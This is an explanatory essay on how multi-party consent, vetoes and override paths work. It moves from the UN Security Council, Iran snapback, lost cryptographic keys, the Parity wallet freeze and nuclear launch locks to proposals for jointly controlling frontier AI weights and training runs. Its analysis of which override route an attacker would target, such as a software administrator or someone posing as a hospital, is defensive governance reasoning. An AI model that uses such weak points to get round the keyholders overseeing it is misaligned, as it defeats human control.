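Acheson thought the dispute over the veto was unnecessary. Punishing a great power would mean war, and states would decide on war themselves, whatever the Council's voting rule. An agreement could reliably provide only early warning. This seems a sound criticism of Baruch's tactics, but dropping the clause would probably not have saved the plan. Stalin had already ordered an urgent programme to build a bomb, and it is hard to imagine him letting a foreign authority run mines and plants in the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

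### A veto over action

The Security Council has 15 members. A substantive decision needs nine votes in favor and no vote against from the five permanent members: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. This is a 9-of-15 rule with five vetoes added. One permanent member can block a resolution, but without a permanent member's help, it takes seven of the ten elected members to do so.

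On the UN Security Council, a permanent member's abstention does not count as a veto, and in practice neither does its absence. In June 1950, the Soviet delegate was boycotting the Council over China's seat when it voted to help defend South Korea. He could have vetoed the resolution if he had attended. The Soviet Union soon returned to its seat. The Council's practice differs from an ordinary k-of-n rule, under which a missing keyholder counts as a refusal.

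The veto keeps the United Nations from authorizing a war against a nuclear power, and it gave the strongest states a reason to join and stay. But it also protects states that are already doing harm. In February 2022, Russia vetoed a resolution that deplored its invasion of Ukraine, although 11 of the 15 Security Council members voted for the resolution. The United States has repeatedly used the veto to protect Israel.

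Whether a veto makes people safer depends on what happens when no decision passes. If an international body must approve a dangerous training run before it starts, one cautious state can use its veto to prevent the run. If the run may proceed until the body votes to stop it, one reckless state can use the same veto to keep it going. A treaty could treat the major powers equally under either rule by giving each a veto, but the effects on safety would be opposite.

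### Snapback

Diplomats reversed the effect of the veto in the Iran nuclear deal of 2015, which lifted UN sanctions in exchange for limits on Iran's nuclear programme. Western governments feared that if Iran broke the deal, Russia or China would veto new sanctions. The UN Security Council therefore adopted a procedure known as snapback. If any state in the deal complained of a serious violation, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Since any permanent member could veto that resolution, a permanent member in the deal could restore the sanctions on its own.

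The United States tried this in 2020, two years after leaving the deal. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members objected that it was no longer a participant, and the Council took no action. The rule clearly set how many keyholders were needed to restore the sanctions, but the parties disagreed about who counted as one.

Britain, France and Germany began the procedure again on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received four of the nine votes it needed, so it failed without a veto. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also received four votes. The sanctions returned that weekend, about three weeks before the procedure would have expired.

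Russia and China called the restoration invalid. UN sanctions depend on states to enforce them, so the three European countries could restore the legal obligation but could not make Russia and China honour it. Sanctions also could not restore knowledge of what Iran possessed. Israel and the United States had bombed its main enrichment sites in June, and inspectors could no longer account for its highly enriched uranium.

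An AI treaty could use the same device by making permission to train large models lapse whenever one party formally complained, unless all the major powers voted to continue it. That would guard well against a state trying to protect its own dangerous project, but it would also make wrongful blocks easy. If each of five states had a 5% chance per year of complaining for an unrelated reason, such as a trade dispute, the chance of at least one such complaint in a year would be about 23%. A penalty for unfounded complaints might help, but someone would then have to decide which complaints were unfounded.

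### Proposals for joint control of AI

Since 2023, researchers and AI companies have proposed several ways for states to share control. *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, suggested an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The new agency would inspect projects above a certain size and could restrict how companies deployed their models, but the companies would keep the weights.

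Other proposals would move the models themselves to an international institution. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, in 2023. It would be the only institution allowed to develop the most advanced AI, and its members would ban such work elsewhere. *A Narrow Path* (2024), by Miotti and colleagues, describes a treaty body with a joint laboratory and an executive board modelled on the UN Security Council, with permanent members that hold vetoes.

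In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argued for a network of secure, non-profit laboratories in different countries, under multilateral oversight, rather than a single laboratory. If a government or a rogue group took over one of them, he reasoned, the others could help defend against it. The Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed a similar balance.

*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, draws on the example of the international satellite organization founded in 1964. Each member's share of the votes depended on its investment. The United States began with 61%, and important decisions needed its votes plus at least 12.5 percentage points from other members. It could therefore block an important decision but not make one alone. Western European countries together held about 30%. The remaining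 members had too few votes to supply the 12.5 points without them, so the Europeans could also block a decision if they voted together.

The strictest proposal is a draft treaty published in 2025 by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and keep large groups of AI chips in monitored facilities, and there would be no joint project.

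| Proposal | Who decides | Who holds the most advanced models | Who can stop work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection agency | The agency, under rules set by states | Companies | The agency, by restricting deployment |
| MAGIC | Member states jointly | The consortium | Member states jointly |
| *A Narrow Path* | A board with permanent members | A joint laboratory | The board, unless a permanent member vetoes |
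| Bengio's network | Multilateral overseers | Several laboratories | The overseers, with other laboratories as a defence |
| Intelsat's original voting rule | Members, by investment | The joint organization | Depends on whether work needs a vote to continue |
| Draft treaty of 2025 | A coalition led by the United States and China | Nobody, above the size limit | The ban applies from the start |

Most of these proposals describe the institutions in more detail than the physical sites. A joint laboratory would have to be located somewhere, and the host country would have the advantage of controlling the surrounding territory, as Turkey does at Incirlik. The members could keep shares of the decryption key in different countries, but they would also need a plan in case the host's army tried to seize the site. That plan might include equipment to erase the model's weights, but then a false alarm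 could destroy the project's work.

With a single laboratory, one theft or one flawed safety test also affects everyone. Compared with MAGIC, Bengio's network reduces the danger from a flawed test if the laboratories use different methods, but it gives thieves more copies to steal. The better choice depends on whether theft or capture of the institution is more likely, and there is little evidence on either.

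In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe how states could stop one another's AI projects without an agreement. They expect states to deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage such projects. Each state capable of sabotage would then have something like a veto over its rivals' projects. Unlike a vote on a board, this veto works only if the state detects the project in time and attacks the right target, and a mistake could start a war.

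A treaty would also need a way to detect cheating, and rivalry between states helps with this. Aarne and Petrie, who studied chips that enforce agreed rules, expect national intelligence agencies to look for violations and report them to an international body, as they do for nuclear weapons. An agency has a strong reason to report a rival's cheating but much less reason to report cheating by its own government or an ally, so the body would need information from both sides.

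### The dialogue between the United States and China

Existing arrangements are far more modest. After President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the US and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and the Chinese government calls it AI. The governments were also to share testing methods through the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

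Neither government needs the other's consent for anything under this agreement. War on the Rocks (2026) notes that the agreement has no means of verification or enforcement, and compares it to the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, which were voluntary steps to reduce misunderstanding. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. A hotline cannot stop a state from acting, but it could prevent retaliation against the wrong party if one government used it to warn the other that a runaway AI system was behind an attack.

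An incident channel works only while both sides answer, and one side is most likely to cut it during serious tension, when it would be most useful. Beijing suspended a hotline with the United States in August 2022, after the Speaker of the House of Representatives visited Taiwan, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. In November 2023 the countries agreed to restore it, but they used it little.

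Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement. Even if both states honour it, each would choose its own human. Trump also announced that the two countries would create "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would contain or when negotiations would begin.

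Trade disputes around the summit show why shared authority would be difficult. Days before it, Washington tightened its limits on China's access to AI chips, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. China's suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was also due to expire that month. If either country had a veto over the other's AI projects, it would be tempted to trade its consent for concessions on chips or minerals, which could delay a safe project for months.

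### What rivals still share

Separate governments may depend on the same few chipmakers, so a flaw in one design could affect data centres in both blocs. American export controls are probably reducing this dependence. Bessent said that Chinese buyers had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they could buy under licence, as China built up its own industry (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Separate chip industries would make the two states more independent as keyholders, but would also make it easier for China to leave an agreement enforced through American chips.

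The states' AI models may be harder to keep independent of each other, because Chinese developers have distilled American models and accurate models tend to make the same errors anyway. War on the Rocks cites research in which some language models, including one from China's DeepSeek, were more likely to recommend nuclear options in simulated crises. If officials in both capitals relied on such models to judge the same warning, each side might conclude that the other was about to strike.

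Rivals also share an interest in keeping others out. In 1968, despite agreeing on little else, the United States and the Soviet Union jointly promoted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let five states keep nuclear weapons and asked everyone else to give them up. The treaty has probably made the world safer, but it also shows that two rivals can readily agree on a rule that mainly burdens others. The United States and China might likewise approve AI rules that protected their own developers and shut out India's or Brazil's. For decisions of this kind, requiring both governments to consent would be little more of a check than requiring only one.

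Giving some keys to states outside both blocs would help if the great powers could not buy their votes. In November 1990, Yemen voted in the Security Council against authorizing force to expel Iraq from Kuwait, and the United States soon cut off an aid programme worth about $70 million. *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (2006), by Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker, found that American aid to a developing country rose by 59% on average while it held an elected seat, and that the increase was largest in years when the Council had important decisions to make.

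## Deadlock, lost keys and emergency overrides

Requiring several parties' consent can block legitimate actions even when all of them are honest and nobody is attacking. A keyholder may lose a key, be ill on the day, or hold out for a favour in return for agreeing. People who fear such blocks often build an override in advance, and the override can be much easier to abuse than the rule it bypasses.

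### Three trustees and one lost key

In autumn 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a professional body for people who study codes and ciphers, held an election for three directors and four officers. Members voted through Helios, an open-source system that encrypts ballots. Three members of the election committee acted as trustees, each with a separate key, and all three had to use their keys to decrypt the result.

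Voting closed on 16 November. Two trustees supplied their parts of the decryption, but the third, Moti Yung, had lost his key. The IACR called this "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" and said it could not obtain the result, in a statement that Gutmann (2025) copied to a mailing list under the title *When your security is too secure*. Turner reports in *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key* that the IACR held the election again from 21 November to 20 December, with the same candidates and voters. Yung resigned as a trustee, and Michel Abdalla, whom the IACR (2025) listed as its president, replaced him.

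The association had required all three keys so that no two trustees could collude to read the votes. For the second election it adopted a 2-of-3 rule and promised clearer written procedures for trustees. heise online's *WTF* calls this a slight weakening of security. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025) pointed out that two trustees could now read the votes together. In the kind of election scheme that *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026) describes, they should still not be able to falsify the result, because the count comes with a proof that anyone can check against the encrypted ballots.

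Another reader proposed a 3-of-5 rule, which would still take three colluders to defeat but would tolerate two lost keys. If each trustee independently has a 2% chance of losing a key, a 3-of-3 rule fails in 5.9% of elections, a 2-of-3 rule in 0.12% and a 3-of-5 rule in 0.008%. The association would have to find two more trustees who can keep a key safe for a month, which is evidently difficult even among cryptographers.

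The mistake did the association little harm beyond a month's delay and some embarrassment, because its members could vote again. With the same mistake, a developer that had encrypted the only copy of a model's weights under a 3-of-3 key could lose everything it had spent on training. Keyholders may also lose a key years before anyone needs it. The internet's root key is fairly safe from this because its holders meet four times a year, but an institution that keeps keys only for emergencies would need regular drills to check that they still work.

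### The wallets that shared a library

In November 2017, the owners of hundreds of multi-signature wallets lost access to their money, although none of them had lost a key. The wallets ran on Ethereum and used software from Parity Technologies. To save on fees, Parity put only a little code in each wallet, which passed most instructions to a single shared contract called the library. Parity had permanently fixed the library's address in each wallet's code.

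Destefanis, Bracciali and colleagues reconstruct what went wrong in *Smart Contracts Vulnerabilities*. The library was itself a working wallet, but Parity had never run its set-up function, so it had no owner. On 6 November, a user called devops199 ran that function, became the owner, and then called another function, meant for retiring old wallets, which erased the library. The other wallets still held their money, but they now sent their instructions to an empty address.

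The deletion froze 587 wallets containing 513,774 ether, according to Parity's account, quoted in Naked Security's *Bug that deleted $300m could have been fixed months ago* (2017). The ether was worth about $160 million at the time, though Fortune (2017) collected early estimates as high as $280 million. The user wrote that he had done it by accident, but one of the victims did not believe him. The owners' choice of threshold made no difference, because a 2-of-3 wallet and a 5-of-9 wallet depended on the same code and froze at the same moment.

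The faulty library contained a fix for an earlier flaw, which thieves had exploited in July to take $32 million from Parity wallets. Parity had put the fixed library back into service the next day. In August, a contributor recommended a further change, but Parity took it for a "convenience enhancement" and left it for a later update.

Destefanis and colleagues suggest that owners should have been able to switch their wallets to a different library. That would have rescued the owners, but a thief with the right to switch could have chosen a library that sent him the money. Requiring as many signatures for a switch as for a payment would remove most of that danger, provided the wallet could check the signatures without relying on the library.

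Because the wallets had no such feature, only a change to Ethereum itself could release the money. The network's operators had made such a change in 2016 to reverse a large theft from an investment fund called The DAO. Parity proposed letting the creator of a destroyed contract put new code at its old address. Hacking Distributed (2017) noted that the change would apply to any contract able to destroy itself, and that the creator could choose the new code. Many people had trusted such contracts because they thought nobody could alter them. Under the proposal, they would have had to trust the creators too. Holders of ether voted against a version of the proposal in April 2018, and the money stayed frozen.

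### Always, never and eight zeros

Nuclear planners call this conflict the always/never dilemma, because weapons should always work when their use is authorized and never when it isn't. *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), the political scientist Peter Feaver's study of civilian control over American nuclear weapons, examines the dilemma and distinguishes assertive control, in which civilians keep a tight hold on the weapons, from delegative control, in which commanders have more freedom to act. Assertive control favours preventing unauthorized use, while delegative control favours ensuring that the weapons can be used when authorized. A lock that can stop an unauthorized launch can also stop an authorized one if the code doesn't arrive.

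The Air Force seems to have settled this conflict on its own for some years. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004), Blair, the former Minuteman launch officer, described a conversation with Robert McNamara, defense secretary for most of the 1960s, who had considered the coded locks on those missiles essential. McNamara was outraged to learn from Blair that Strategic Air Command, which ran the missile force, had set them all to zeros and that the crews knew it. According to Blair, the command worried less about an unauthorized launch than about a lock that might interfere with an authorized one.

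The Air Force denied this in a document for Congress, stating that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable or launch a Minuteman. Blair (2015) replied with evidence from the Air Force's own manuals. In 1973, crews were to leave the eight code wheels on their panel at 00000000 under normal conditions. Their launch checklist had a step for turning the switch that unlocked the missiles but none for entering a different code. After Strategic Air Command installed new panels in 1977, crews had to enter a code that arrived with the launch order.

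The phrase "under normal conditions" leaves some room for a different setting in wartime, and Blair was defending a claim he had made himself. But he also quotes Strategic Air Command's declassified history for 1977, which describes the change as removing the launch enable code from the launch centre. It seems that crews had the code in front of them until then, so it would not have restrained them, whatever its digits were.

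The command fixed the lock mainly to save money. It wanted fewer crews working longer hours, so it planned to let one officer nap while the other stayed on duty. That would weaken the two-person rule, so to compensate, the new panels were meant to make a launch depend on someone outside the bunker. Blair adds that officers had already been sleeping on duty.

Another risk of depending on an outside code is that an attack might kill everyone able to send it. Blair (2014), discussing Eric Schlosser's book on nuclear accidents, describes secret American studies that concluded a small number of Soviet weapons could kill America's leaders and destroy their means of sending launch orders. Successive presidents gave senior commanders authority in advance to launch under certain conditions. This made it less likely that a legitimate launch would be blocked, but it also let more people start a nuclear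 war without asking the president.

### Four common override paths

Most override paths belong to one of four types:

- **Emergency powers** let one person or a small group act alone when there is no time to ask the others. Much then depends on who may declare an emergency and when it ends.
- **Recovery keys** restore access after someone loses an ordinary key. Anyone who can use the recovery key alone can do so when nothing has been lost. ICANN's ability to drill open its officers' boxes serves the same purpose.
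- **The right to update software** is necessary because all software has faults. Whoever has it can change the program that counts the consents.
- **The right to replace keyholders** is necessary because people die, resign and turn out to be unsuitable. Whoever has it can keep replacing them until enough agree.

President Nixon used the last of these on 20 October 1973. He ordered Attorney General Elliot Richardson to dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate break-in and its cover-up. Richardson resigned instead, and his deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and left. Robert Bork, the third in line, dismissed Cox that evening.

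If each potential replacement independently has an 80% chance of refusing an improper order, a president has a 49% chance of finding someone who will obey within three attempts, and an 89% chance within ten. The refusals in 1973 still made the dismissal of the special prosecutor a public scandal, and Nixon soon had to accept a new one. A right to replace people who refuse is less dangerous if using it takes time and happens in public.

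### The easiest path sets the threshold

A system's true threshold is the smallest number of parties who can cause an action by any route. Suppose nine keyholders control the release of a model's weights under a 5-of-9 rule, and each independently has a 1% chance of being compromised in a year. One administrator, who also has a 1% chance of being compromised, can change the software that counts the approvals, perhaps to accept one instead of five. The table compares this arrangement with other ways to control updates to the software.

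| Who can change the software | Fewest parties whose failure allows a release | Yearly chance of a wrongful authorization |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5 | 1 in 80 million |
| One administrator | 1 | 1 in 100 |
| Any two of three administrators | 2 | 1 in 3,400 |
| Any five of the nine keyholders | 5 | 1 in 80 million |

With the administrator, a wrongful release is about 800,000 times more likely. Raising the main rule to 7-of-9 would not help, because a thief would target the administrator instead of the keyholders. The increase is smaller if the keyholders share weaknesses. With a beta factor of 10%, the 5-of-9 rule alone has a 0.1% chance of failing each year, and the administrator raises this to about 1.1%.

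The administrator does little to prevent wrongful blocks. If each keyholder is unavailable 5% of the time, the 5-of-9 rule alone blocks a legitimate release about once in 30,000 attempts. An administrator with the same availability, willing to step in whenever needed, would reduce this to once in 600,000. Few institutions would knowingly accept a 1% yearly risk of theft for that improvement. They usually give an administrator this power because somebody has to repair the software, and they may not think of it as a key.

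The bottom row of the table would solve the problem if the software always worked well enough to count the votes for its own repair, but as Parity's wallets showed, it may not. An institution could instead keep the administrator but delay every update by two weeks and let any three of the nine keyholders cancel it in that time. If each keyholder had an independent 50% chance of noticing a malicious change, fewer than three would notice it 9% of the time, and the risk from the administrator would fall from 1% to about 0.09% a year. This estimate assumes that keyholders read updates carefully. The delay would also leave known flaws unfixed for two weeks, so engineers would soon ask for an exception for urgent repairs, which would create another override path.

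### What unanimity costs

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock gave an influential answer to the old question in political economy of how many consents to require. They imagined a person choosing a voting rule before knowing which proposals will come up or which side of them she will be on. As the required majority grows, other people become less likely to impose decisions that harm her, but reaching a decision takes more time and bargaining. The best rule minimizes the combined burden of harmful decisions and bargaining.

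This table shows the costs to a group of nine, in millions of dollars. The figures are invented, but they have the shape that Buchanan and Tullock describe.

| Consents required | Cost of deciding | Cost of harmful decisions | Total | Total if harmful decisions cost ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 64 | 65 | 641 |
| 3 | 3 | 16 | 19 | 163 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 45 |
| 7 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 20 |
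| 9 | 40 | 0.25 | 40.25 | 42.5 |

Five consents are best for ordinary decisions and seven for more dangerous ones. Buchanan and Tullock also concluded that no single majority threshold suits every decision, and that there is no special reason to prefer a simple majority.

Deciding becomes much harder in the last row because of holdouts. A keyholder who demands a favour in return for consent can expect the others to ask someone else if only seven of nine must agree. But if all nine must agree, every keyholder can demand a favour, including one who privately supports the proposal.

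This did serious harm to Poland–Lithuania. From the middle of the seventeenth century, a single deputy could end a session of its parliament, the Sejm, and cancel everything it had passed. Foreign powers found it cheap to bribe one deputy. Only one Sejm passed any laws during the thirty-year reign of Augustus III, which ended in 1763. Politicians could override the veto by forming a confederation, an association of nobles with a declared purpose. The Sejm could then meet under the confederation's authority and decide by majority. A confederated Sejm adopted the constitution of 1791, which abolished the veto.

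Buchanan and Tullock count the harm from decisions a group makes but give less attention to the harm from failing to make one, a weakness that matters for safety. In a 1969 article, the political scientist Douglas Rae found that simple majority rule serves a person best if she is equally likely to support or oppose a proposal and minds losing one she supports as much as having to accept one she opposes. A high threshold therefore suits only decisions like publishing a dangerous model's weights, where a wrongful authorization does much more harm than a wrongful block.

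### When consent lapses

Both accounts treat a vote as a single event, but many AI activities continue for months. Someone has to decide what happens if the keyholders agree at first but later stop responding or can't agree again.

One way to handle deadlock is to stop by default when the parties don't agree. Most American government agencies must halt much of their work when Congress has not approved their funding, as they did for 43 days in autumn 2025. AI chips that lock when their rules expire would work similarly. Stopping by default protects well against keyholders who are bribed, asleep or dead, but it lets anyone who can withhold consent threaten a shutdown to get what they want. It also needs exceptions. In a government shutdown, staff who protect life and property keep working, and officials have some freedom to decide which staff qualify.

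The alternative is to let an activity continue when the parties deadlock. The US Federal Election Commission has six members, with no more than three from one party, and needs four votes to open an investigation. If the commissioners split three to three, the campaign under suspicion carries on. Continuing by default avoids accidental stoppages, but it favors those who want the activity to continue. The snapback procedure for Iran instead made the return of sanctions the default.

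A third possibility is an asymmetric rule, in which a few keyholders can stop an activity but many must agree to start or resume it. Many airlines use a version of this in the cockpit, where either pilot can call off a landing. Requiring more votes for a stop reduces needless stops but raises the risk of missing a real danger. Suppose five keyholders watch a long training run, and each independently has a 1% chance per month of demanding a needless stop and a 30% chance of missing a real danger.

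| Votes needed to stop the run | Chance of a needless stop in a month | Chance that the group fails to stop a real danger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 4.9% | 0.2% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.1% | 3.1% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.001% | 16% |

Letting any one keyholder stop the run looks attractive because the developer can save the weights and resume later, losing mainly the cost of idle chips. However, a keyholder working for a competitor could demand a stop every month. To limit this, one vote could stop the run for a week, with three votes needed to extend the stop and four to resume early. The designers could also cap how often each keyholder may stop the run alone.

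A 4-of-5 rule already has some of this asymmetry if the keyholders must renew their consent every week, because two refusals are enough to end the activity. If they consent only once, at the start, later refusals have no effect. For activities that can be interrupted, frequent renewal therefore matters as much as the threshold. It doesn't help with publishing weights, because that is finished within an afternoon.

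Stopping can be more dangerous than continuing. Before each take-off, pilots calculate a speed above which they should normally continue even if an engine fails, because too little runway remains to stop. An AI system that helps run a power grid may have no threshold as clearly defined, and shutting it down abruptly could do more damage than letting it run for a few more hours.

### Delays that hold up defenders

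Some dangerous AI capabilities are also useful for defence, so wrongful blocks do more harm than they first appear to. Suppose a new model can find serious flaws in the software that hospitals and power companies use, and a hostile group will have a similar model in six months, whether through theft, distillation or its own research. If the keyholders take three months to approve access for defenders, the defenders lose half of the time available for repairs, and they lose all of it if the keyholders refuse.

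Defenders who cannot get approval may also use a different model, as Hugging Face did after its break-in. The keyholders then cannot see what the defenders are doing, and the other model may be weaker.

One remedy is to require different numbers of consents for different acts. Publishing a model's weights should require many consents, and silence should count as refusal. A security team that uses the same model through a monitored service never receives the weights, and the developer can end its access within seconds. Two of nine keyholders might reasonably grant such access for three days, with more keyholders needed to extend it. If hospitals already depend on a model, the approved version should probably keep running by default while the keyholders argue about its successor.

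The emergency route would then be the easiest path for an attacker, who would try to pose as a hospital. A time limit helps less here than it does with an engineer's temporary access to a server, because three days may be enough to find a flaw that can be used as a weapon, and the attacker would still know about it after access ended. The keyholders would have only hours to judge an emergency request, and they would have to consider that the person making it might be an attacker.

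They can do much of that work in advance by checking likely defenders' identities, agreeing on what each may use the model for, and rehearsing the procedure. Approving defenders in advance resembles the authority that presidents gave their commanders, and it has the same drawback, because each approved party is another whose failure could cause a wrongful authorization. If 50 organizations had standing approval and each independently had a 1% chance of being compromised in a year, the chance that at least one was compromised would be 39%. Approving fewer organizations would reduce that risk but leave more hospitals waiting for a vote.
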